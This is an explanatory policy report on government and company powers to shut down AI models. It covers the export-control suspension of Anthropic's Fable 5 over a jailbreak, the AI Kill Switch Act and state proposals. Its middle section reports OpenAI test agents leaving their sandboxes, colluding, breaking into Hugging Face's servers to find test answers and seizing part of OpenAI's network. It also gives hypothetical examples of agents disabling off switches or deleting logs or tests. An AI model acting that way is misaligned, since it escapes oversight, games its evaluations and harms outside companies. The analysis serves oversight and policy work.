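Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply with the order, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. Willison (2026), a programmer, had a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. The model last replied just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern Time, and a minute later the script received an error message recommending another Claude model, Opus 4.8. If both accounts are right, at least one user kept access for three hours after the deadline.

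### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Commerce treated everyone except US citizens and lawful permanent residents as foreign, regardless of location. A French engineer working in Chicago on a temporary visa, for example, could not use Fable 5. An email address, payment card or internet connection may suggest where a user is, but it does not prove citizenship. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately.

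Many people also reach a model through another company's product. If a bank's payment assistant ran on Fable 5, Anthropic would see the bank's requests but know nothing about the customers behind them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned businesses in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the restriction could extend to internal tools and automated agents that passed requests to the models. Because letting the wrong person through carried criminal penalties, Anthropic's only safe course was to refuse access to everyone.

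The order even covered the company's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this kind of control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The government could have issued a better-targeted order. It was worried about one kind of request, and Anthropic's safeguards already sorted requests by content. Commerce could have told Anthropic to block more cybersecurity requests from all users until the flaw was repaired, which would have left Fable 5 available for writing, analysis and most programming. The eventual repair worked in much the same way.

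Mythos 5 came back first for some users, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Officials could approve a list of known organisations far more easily than they could check the nationality of the general public.

### The government's fear and Anthropic's replies

A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests so that a model does something its safeguards should prevent. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found one that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive reportedly told federal officials about the research.

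Rozenshtein summarises the government's side of what followed, as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the administration reluctantly issued the order as a last resort. He described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". If his account is accurate, Anthropic had a chance to correct the problem voluntarily, as medical device companies usually do. Anthropic has not mentioned such a request in its public statements on the order.

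Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued on the night of the shutdown, made three main objections. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The flaw appeared minor, since the demonstration Anthropic had seen found only a few simple, known vulnerabilities. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities without a jailbreak. The company also said it had received no report of a jailbreak leading to harm.

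Anthropic's account of 30 June added that Fable 5 had, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which made the flaw look somewhat more serious. But every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If that is right, barring foreigners from Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from them.

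Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result of those tests, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The signatories argued that finding such flaws was an ordinary part of defending computer systems, and that the order took a useful tool away from American defenders.

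The tests show only what the jailbreak had produced so far, and a method that unlocks a harmless task might unlock a dangerous one when applied to a different target. Anthropic maintained that the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities, but officials could not be sure of that on 12 June. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* therefore calls it the conservative choice to impose a fast, sweeping suspension and leave the technical argument until later.

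That reasoning is strongest when stopping a system causes little disruption. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days and its users could use Opus 4.8 instead, so a short pause was easier to justify than it would have been for a model that hospitals had relied on for a year. The reasoning gives weaker support for keeping the order in place after Anthropic showed that other models could do the same things.

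Some observers suspected that the order was meant to punish Anthropic. In February the president had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the defence department had designated it a supply chain risk. The defence secretary celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable abilities. This does not prove that the security concern was a pretext, but outsiders cannot tell whether an order is a precaution or a punishment when the agency sends it privately and gives no reasons.

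An authority can order a shutdown before anyone is injured. The US nuclear regulator did so in 1979, when it closed five reactors over a calculation error. But the reactors' owners knew what the error was and what they had to redo.

### Export law as a shutdown power

Commerce normally adds a product to its export controls by publishing a rule, often after inviting comments. It can also require a single company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and which the government doesn't publish. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but that the breadth of the letter to Anthropic was unprecedented.

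The letter to Anthropic cited two legal provisions. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other covers exports that might serve military intelligence in specified countries, including Russia and China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the second provision an odd choice, because the order applied to people of every foreign nationality and did not explain what military-intelligence use the models would serve.

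A harder problem is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export at all. The answer depends on what the government is trying to control:

- **The weights.** These are the clearest example of technology that export law can cover, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. A control on them would affect mainly the company's foreign staff.
- **Dangerous outputs.** Export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include code for a cyberattack. It would not cover a recipe or a marketing plan.
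- **Any use of the model.** This is how Anthropic understood the order. It requires the government to treat a reply from a chatbot as a "release" of the technology behind it.

According to the Harvard essay, that last step is a considerable stretch. Customers never see the weights or the source code, and regulators have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could answer that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its replies (distillation). But people can also reconstruct source code from a program's executable version, and the rules do not treat sharing that version with a foreigner as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law covered it.

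Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser quoted by Gizmodo, thought the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". Anthropic could have relied on that reading and kept Fable 5 running, but it would have risked prosecution if a court disagreed. An order can therefore shut down a system even if its legal basis is weak.

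### Few ways to contest the order

In the letter, Commerce told Anthropic to apply for export licences through a government website. The controls would remain in force until Commerce changed or cancelled them in another letter. Export regulations generally allow the government up to 90 days to decide on an application, five times as long as the controls lasted.

Aviation law lets companies seek court review of a grounding, and medical device law gives them an early hearing on a stop-use order. The export control statute offers much less protection because it exempts decisions like this one from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law normally used to challenge federal agencies in court. A challenger has to argue instead that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

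Legion Legaltech, a customer, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that access to a model over the internet is not a release of technology. It also argued that the model and its outputs are informational materials, which a separate sanctions law protects from control. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so even a quick ruling would probably have come too late to shorten the shutdown.

Anthropic chose to negotiate and sent senior technical staff to Washington within days. It said in a statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive had called for such a power earlier the same month, with outside assessment and protection against political favouritism.

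### What ended the shutdown

The letter did not say what Anthropic had to fix. Over the next two weeks the company reviewed Amazon's report with officials and trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and replies and blocks the dangerous ones. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers instead.

Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but an attacker who can keep trying may still succeed. With a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, 100 attempts would give about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that the few replies that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and it also monitors for patterns of misuse. Researchers at Commerce's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were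 extremely strong. Their view of the old safeguards makes the original order harder to defend.

The new safeguard also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so customers are still paying part of the price of the restart.

Commerce obtained commitments from Anthropic as well as a fix. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic also lists early government access to its most capable new models and computing power for government research. Several of these commitments build on work the company was already doing, and some have little to do with the jailbreak. A company will agree to a lot to get its best product back online, which is a reason to publish restart conditions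 before negotiations begin.

The classifier fixed one jailbreak, and there will be others. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant, and warned that a standard under which one narrow jailbreak justifies a recall would halt new releases across the industry. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has begun drafting a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is:

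| Criterion | When the score is high |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak gives even experts abilities that other tools lack |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works within a try or two, without much skill |
| Discoverability | People can already find the technique online |

Based on Anthropic's description, the Amazon jailbreak would score low for capability gain and breadth. It might score high for ease, because it involved little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. A regulator could use such a scale to define what triggers a shutdown, but it should choose the threshold and check the scores itself, because the companies drafting the scale are the ones that would be shut down.

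### What it cost

Anthropic's public statements on the suspension don't give a figure for its cost. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), which reports on the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing, also doesn't give one. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns that similar orders could follow and cause "significant reputational harm". It also mentions possible material revenue losses, but links these to the government's actions in February.

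The direct loss was probably small for a company of Anthropic's size. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*, Anthropic charged businesses that paid by use twice as much for Fable 5 as for Opus 4.8 at launch, and subscribers had Fable 5 at no extra cost until 22 June. Anthropic therefore lost no additional fees from subscribers in the first ten days of the shutdown.

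A business that had planned to spend $1,000 a day on Fable 5 would pay Anthropic $500 a day for the same amount of work on Opus 4.8, a difference of $9,000 over 18 days. The difference might be smaller, because Anthropic had promoted Fable 5 as needing fewer attempts to finish a task. If the business moved to a competitor, Anthropic would lose the full $18,000 and perhaps the customer.

The company's October filing shows revenue of $16.3 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Even a loss of $100 million would be about 0.6% of that, and hard to pick out in the accounts of a business growing this fast.

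Customers' costs are just as uncertain. Software that requested Fable 5 by name received an error until someone changed the setting. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every tool that could call either model, redirect or disable it, check which foreign staff had access and keep records of what they did. It also warned that a substitute model might need its own review, for example to comply with data-handling rules or promises to clients. Switching models could take a programmer minutes, but a bank that has to validate each model before using it might need weeks. Few such customers can have depended on Fable 5 only three days after its launch.

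After the order, the forecasting company FutureSearch became less confident that Anthropic would soon list on the stock market. On 18 June it cut its estimate of the chance of a listing by late May 2027 from about 88% to 78% (*How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast*, 2026). It also lowered its pessimistic valuation of Anthropic from $750 billion to $627 billion, but left its central revenue forecast unchanged. After the controls ended, it raised the pessimistic valuation to about $720 billion. These are one forecaster's estimates, and the feared delay did not happen, because Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November.

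The order also deepened European leaders' anxiety about depending on American AI, according to Gizmodo. President Trump refused a request from Keir Starmer, then British prime minister, for an exemption. Foreign customers now know that the US government can cut off their access in an evening, which gives them a reason to keep a second supplier even if its model is worse.

### The slower route: Federal Trade Commission orders

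The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also stop a company from using AI, but it has to build a case first. It can act against a business practice that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. It can also act against deception, such as false claims about a product's safety.

In December 2023 the FTC used this power against Rite Aid. The pharmacy chain had used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters in hundreds of its shops. According to the FTC's complaint, false matches led staff to follow customers, accuse them in front of their families and call the police. Staff searched an 11-year-old girl after one such match. In less than a week, the system flagged one person as entering its shops more than 900 times, at over 130 locations across the country. The FTC also alleged that false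 matches were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban, which a court made binding in 2024.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Rite Aid |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A reported jailbreak, with no known harm | False matches that led staff to accuse and search shoppers |
| Who decided | Commerce alone, by private letter | The FTC and a court, with the company's consent |
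| What stopped | Two models, for all customers | One company's use of facial recognition in its shops |
| Restart condition | None in the letter | Five years, then testing and monitoring of any new system |
| Timing | Three days after launch | More than three years after Rite Aid had stopped using the system |

The ban stopped Rite Aid from bringing the technology back and served as a warning to other retailers, but it did not protect shoppers while the system was running. The public could also read the allegations and the conditions, whereas they could not read the Commerce letter until a news organisation published it.

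The FTC had ordered other companies to delete models before Rite Aid. In 2021 it made the photo-storage company Everalbum delete facial recognition models built from users' photos, and in 2022 it obtained a similar order against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent. Deletion stops a company from profiting from data it had no right to use, and the company can train a lawful replacement. Deletion would be a poor response to a jailbreak, because the replacement would probably have similar weaknesses.

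The FTC would have had difficulty stopping Fable 5. It would have needed evidence that the jailbreak was likely to injure consumers, and Anthropic could have replied that much weaker models offered attackers the same help. The agency can ask a federal judge for an emergency order, and judges have granted these within days in fraud cases, but they expect evidence.

Neither law was written for AI emergencies, and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would create a power specifically for them. A sensible compromise would let an agency stop a model at once, as Commerce did, but have the order lapse after ten days unless the agency showed a judge its evidence. Under that rule, either Fable 5 would have been back by 22 June or Anthropic would have known what it had to fix.

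## The Hugging Face breach and the AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act is a bill in the US Congress that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order the largest AI companies to restrict their models or shut them down. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had admitted that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download.

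The sponsors present the breach as a reason to pass the bill, but they had already drafted it. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. The timing may help explain why the bill's wording fits the breach badly.

### How a cybersecurity test reached another company

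In early July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an experimental model that the company never intended to release caused most of the trouble, although GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. The tests ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep the models off the internet. OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the models' full abilities.

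The test had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on these tasks got onto the internet to look for answers and shared what they found with other agents that were supposed to work alone. Over the weekend of 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers, where they expected to find solutions. Most already had the correct answer but had wrongly concluded that OpenAI would also check how they reached it, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

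Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that its services use. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had also entered four accounts on other services and gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network, but had not affected its customers' data. Neither company reported injuries or gave a figure for its losses.

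Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first, stopped it and reported it to law enforcement. When it announced the breach on 16 July, it didn't know whose AI was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began, and its staff linked it to the breach the next day. Even if the bill had been law on 16 July, the Secretary would not have known which company to order.

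OpenAI had missed earlier chances to act. In late May one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp the extent of this behaviour. They repaired the affected system and the tests resumed, but by 8 July the agents were back on the internet. The manufacturer of the Therac-25 radiation machine made the same mistake when it repaired one part and let treatment continue before understanding the fault.

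### OpenAI's response

OpenAI stopped the tests, encrypted the experimental model and paused some training of models it did intend to release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold while staff ran smaller ones to check the models' behaviour. The company described the cost and delay as significant but gave no figures.

It also began writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as the US nuclear regulator did when it closed five reactors in 1979.

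OpenAI now requires software to monitor the reasoning its more capable models write while using tools in training and tests. It estimates this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI made the estimate knowing what to look for, and an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour might be harder to catch.

Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated how the models had behaved, but the decision to resume work remained OpenAI's. The company's response is evidence that a developer can stop its own models without an order, but weaker evidence that a developer will do so in time, given what OpenAI's staff had seen in May.

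### Which companies the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives bill covers a company only if all of its coverage tests are met. The AI system must have taken more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at current US cloud prices. The company must run that system, or a product that incorporates it, and offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

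If renting one AI chip costs $2 an hour, $100 million pays for 10,000 chips for about 208 days. Because the threshold depends on current prices, a model can drop below it without becoming any safer. If prices halve, computing power that cost $150 million would cost $75 million. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations does not change with prices.

TechTarget expects the revenue floor to limit the bill mostly to major AI developers and systems builders. The bill would almost certainly not cover the bank with the payment assistant, because the assistant would not earn the bank $500 million. The company that supplied the underlying model might be covered, and would then need to be able to cut off the bank's access to it.

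A start-up could train a very capable model and stay exempt until the year after its sales passed the floor. A company that gives away its weights might never be covered. The Secretary could close such gaps by updating both definitions, which the bill requires by rule within 90 days and every year after that. The rule must consider what the models can do and how companies release their weights. This flexibility suits a fast-moving technology, but it would also let the official who issues the shutdown orders decide which companies are subject to them.

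### Four required switches and a list of milder measures

The Secretary would also have 90 days to write a rule requiring each covered company to be able to:

- stop the system from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend access for an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as a risk
- shut the system down.

The bill doesn't explain how the last of these differs from the first. Shutting a system down might include halting its training, which would matter for a model like OpenAI's experimental one.

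Suspending a pattern of use is the most precise of the four, and would have suited the June jailbreak better than withdrawing two models.

The bill also lists milder measures, such as throttling the system, disabling one capability or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. Lieu describes the approach as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do", but when writing the rule, the Secretary only has to consider requiring these measures. Although an emergency order must be proportionate, a company might have no way to throttle its system if the rule had left out throttling. Replacing "consider" with "require" would bring the bill into line with Lieu's description.

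### What would count as an incident

The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill defines four kinds, and the examples here are illustrations:

| Covered incident | Example | Must it cause harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down | An agent disables its off switch to finish a task | No |
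| Unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | A trading agent loses $460 million in 45 minutes | Yes |
| The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | An agent deletes the log of what it did | No |
| Loss of control, where the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | An agent obtains its own weights without permission | No |

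The harm threshold is the clearest trigger, but it is high. The Therac-25 overdoses, which killed at least three patients, would not have met the ten-death threshold. Either 737 MAX crash would have, but the Secretary would still have to determine that the system's conduct caused the deaths. After the second crash, the US aviation regulator spent three days looking for that kind of link while other countries grounded the aircraft.

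The remaining triggers allow action before anyone is hurt, but their wording is much vaguer. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a bug might instead delete the test that exposed it. The agent would then have pursued a goal that nobody intended, which could count as a loss of control under a literal reading of the bill. A large provider might have to report thousands of such cases. Lawmakers could avoid this by also requiring a credible risk of serious harm.

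The bill's text allows a shutdown order only after an incident has happened, though some descriptions suggest a wider power. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) refers to models "that the government deems too dangerous", and Lieu refers to models that pose a catastrophic risk. Requiring an incident would make it harder to shut down a model on suspicion. The Secretary would also have to wait to order a shutdown if an audit found that a model could help people build a biological weapon but nobody had yet used it that way.

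### Why the bill might have missed the breach

An event counts as a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a structured test of their hacking ability, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion covers the whole episode.

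The government could reply that Hugging Face's live servers were not part of any test, and that the agents left the controlled environment once they reached the internet. This is a sensible reading, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have grounds to contest an order. OpenAI would qualify through its commercial models, but it might also dispute whether the bill covers the research model, which it kept to itself and earned nothing from.

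Excluding tests makes sense because researchers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, and companies might test less if they had to report every simulated act of sabotage. But safeguards are often weakest during tests. When OpenAI repeated the evaluation with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in some cases by a hundredfold or more. The exclusion therefore covers the conditions in which the breach was most likely. A better version would exclude behaviour that stays inside the test environment and cover anything that affects outsiders.

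The reporting duty might have been more useful than the shutdown power. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The unauthorised messages and internet access began while OpenAI was training its models, and training is not obviously a structured test. If what the team saw in late May had counted as a loss of control, a report would have been due by mid-June, almost four weeks before the break-in. Officials might have ignored the report, but someone outside the team would have had the information in writing.

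*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) claims that the bill also addresses the problems behind the June order against Anthropic. This is also doubtful, because a jailbreak with no known harm does not clearly fit any of the four kinds of incident.

### From the order to the appeal

An emergency order would work as follows:

1. The Secretary, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that an incident has occurred.
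2. The Secretary orders the company to take proportionate action. No court has to approve this.
3. As soon as practicable, the company preserves the model's weights and activity data, tells users how the order may affect them and confirms that it has complied.
4. The Secretary verifies this through an audit, data from the system, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. The Secretary must also report the order to Congress.
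5. Within 48 hours of the order, the company can ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to reply, and silence counts as a refusal.
6. The company can ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days of its issue.

Preserving the weights, unlike deleting them, lets investigators study the faulty model and makes a restart possible. Independent verification is also valuable because a company's confirmation may show only that someone sent the command, as the valve light did at Three Mile Island.

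The appeal is faster than anything Anthropic had in June, but 48 hours is very little time to investigate a fault and write a technical case. The bill also does not say that petitioning a court pauses the order, so the company would have to persuade the judges to suspend it while they considered the case.

The bill sets no end date for an emergency order and doesn't require the Secretary to lift it once the company has repaired the system. A repair could easily take longer than the 48 hours the company has to petition for reconsideration. After that, the company would have to negotiate, as Anthropic did. An amendment could require each order to list what the company must prove to have it lifted, and give the Secretary a deadline for judging the evidence.

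Outsiders might also learn little about the reasons for an order. Congress would receive a report, but the bill sets no deadline for it and exempts the companies' confidential submissions from public-records laws. Some secrecy is necessary when the details would help attackers, but a short public statement of what triggered the order and the condition for restarting would not reveal much.

### A fine that matters most to the smallest companies

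A company that broke the bill's general requirements, for example by failing to report an incident, could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day. The maximum for disobeying the emergency provisions would be $20 million a day. The Secretary would have to offer a hearing first and consider factors such as good faith and past violations. Minor breaches that a company corrects within 30 days would not count.

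A firm at the $500 million revenue floor earns about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so even the lower fine could exceed its daily revenue. The higher fine is almost fifteen times that revenue, but it becomes less important as a company grows:

| Annual revenue from the technology | Average revenue per day | Time needed to earn $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.4 million | About 15 days |
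| $7.3 billion | $20 million | 1 day |
| $50 billion | $137 million | About 3.5 hours |

If a full shutdown stopped all of this revenue, the smallest covered firm would lose $1.4 million a day by obeying and up to $20 million by refusing. The largest firm in the table would lose $137 million a day by obeying, so the fine alone would not make refusing more expensive than obeying. The EU's daily penalty of up to 5% of daily turnover would be less than $20 million for any firm with annual revenue below $146 billion.

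The Secretary can refer a case to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal court to act. For the biggest companies, this power matters more than fines, because executives who might accept a fine as a business cost are less likely to defy a judge.

### The case for a government power

Rep. Ted Lieu's office published supporting statements from several campaign groups. In one, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argues that no law guarantees the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. A company that can stop a system may also choose not to. Cruise's executives refused to ground their robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian, and California's regulator had to do it.

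A statutory power could also be fast. Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary could determine that an incident had occurred and issue an order on the same day, whereas the EU's general procedure could take weeks and the Federal Trade Commission usually takes years. A same-day order would still be too slow for a fault like Knight Capital's, which needs an automatic limit to stop it, but it could have helped with an intrusion that lasted days, provided officials knew where it came from.

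Lieu's best argument is that emergencies "are the wrong time to invent procedure." The June order showed that the government will use whatever law is available. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's view that Washington already has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent standard for using it. If that is right, rejecting the bill would leave that power with fewer limits and a weaker right of appeal than the bill would provide.

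Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares shutdown controls to brakes, which let people drive faster. He argues that companies that can stop their agents will win customers their competitors can't. That advantage may not be enough to make companies build the controls without a law, because customers cannot easily check a provider's kill switch and may not pay extra for a good one until somebody verifies it.

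The supporters also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters favoured requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability, though this doesn't settle who should be able to use it. Klaassen and Frazier mention another poll in which half of US adults said that AI development should pause. Such widespread worry makes political pressure for a shutdown more likely after an accident, which is a reason to write the rules beforehand.

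### The case against it

H.R. 9917 only partly addresses Klaassen and Frazier's complaint that kill-switch proposals are too unclear. It specifies who acts but not what a full shutdown includes, and its loss-of-control trigger is so broad that a determined official could probably find a qualifying incident at any large AI company.

Vague triggers are more dangerous when politicians control the power. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. Later administrations would inherit that power. The Secretary and the two officials the Secretary must consult all serve under the president, and no independent body has to confirm that an incident occurred. Some observers already suspected a political motive behind the June order.

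An official could also misuse the narrow switches. A company would need to be able to suspend users whom the Secretary identified as likely to break its terms of service, and an emergency order can include such suspensions. After a minor incident, an administration might use an order to cut off a critic or a foreign company while leaving the model on for everyone else. That would attract less attention than a full shutdown, though the customer might lose just as much.

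The other main danger is disruption. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a mandatory switch could cause the catastrophe it is supposed to prevent. For example, an attacker could steal access to the switch and turn off a model that hospitals, banks and power companies all use. An official could do similar damage by mistake. The bill requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rule, but not when issuing an emergency order, which only has to be proportionate to the incident.

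Losing access to a model can also hinder the people responding to an attack. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the intruders' activity with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own machines. A shutdown order during an attack could leave other defenders without the model they were using, unless they had prepared an alternative.

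These objections count much more against the power to give orders than against the duties to build switches and report incidents. Ji and colleagues note that only some kill-switch proposals would let officials order a shutdown. Congress could therefore pass the duties first and keep negotiating over the power. If it creates the power, requiring an independent technical finding and quick judicial review would reduce the risk of abuse. Both would take time, so the Secretary would need to be able to issue an order first and justify it within days.

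### Rival bills and state law

Congress has at least two other kill-switch bills, S. 5417 in the Senate and one from Representative Thomas Kean, a New Jersey Republican. Ji and colleagues group both with H.R. 9917 as proposals to require a way to interrupt an AI system quickly. The FRONTIER Act has caused a larger dispute because it would limit what states can do.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act is H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, lists duties that increase with a developer's size, including risk-management plans, independent audits and incident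 reports. The list does not include a power to order a shutdown.

The bill would also pre-empt, or override, differing state rules on how developers disclose, audit and report catastrophic risks, and set one national standard instead, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an earlier draft, which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues released in June, would have pre-empted state laws on AI development for three years.

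Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a campaign group that supports the AI Kill Switch Act, objects to the FRONTIER Act's pre-emption of state safeguards. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also criticises the lack of a route for whistleblowers to report violations. H.R. 9917 also lacks one. OpenAI's experience in May suggests that such a route could be useful, because employees may see a warning sign weeks before their managers understand it.

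H.R. 9917 does not pre-empt state AI laws in general. It overrides state public-records laws for the information companies submit, but states could still require their own kill switches. Under the FRONTIER Act, their power to do so would depend on how courts read its national standard. A shutdown requirement is not obviously a rule about transparency, auditing or reporting, but a state requirement that companies report on their kill switches might be pre-empted.

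The argument for a single national rule is stronger for shutdown orders than for requirements to build kill switches. A company that builds a switch to satisfy one state has it everywhere, so a second state's requirement may add little cost. Conflicting orders are a bigger problem, because if a state ordered a model shut down while a federal agency needed it to defend a power grid, the company could not satisfy both. Congress could reserve emergency orders for the federal government and let states set stricter requirements for building and testing the switches.

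In August, Lieu said Congress needed to pass the AI Kill Switch Act this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). By early December, neither it nor any rival bill had become law. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse unless a member reintroduces it.

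## California and Britain: proposals to test the switch in advance

A company can claim to have a kill switch without ever having used it. In 2026 a California government report and an amendment to a British bill proposed requiring companies to show, before any emergency, that their switches work. The California proposal would apply to developers of large AI systems, and the British one to data centre operators. Neither had become law by early December.

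### California returns to an idea it had rejected

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. LegiPlex's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* sets out the bill's requirement that developers have the means to shut a model down fully before they begin training it. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that an analysis by the California State Assembly calls "very light-touch" and that relies mainly on companies publishing their safety plans and reporting serious incidents.

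Newsom changed course after AI agents broke into other companies' systems, in some cases going undetected for months. On 18 September 2026 he signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. It gave the state's Government Operations Agency two months to advise on whether requiring a kill switch, checked by independent organisations "on an ongoing basis", was feasible and likely to work, but it didn't itself require anyone to build one.

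The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on it, including Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on legal and technical systems for AI, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the main proposals, which would require companies to develop verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models and allow the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

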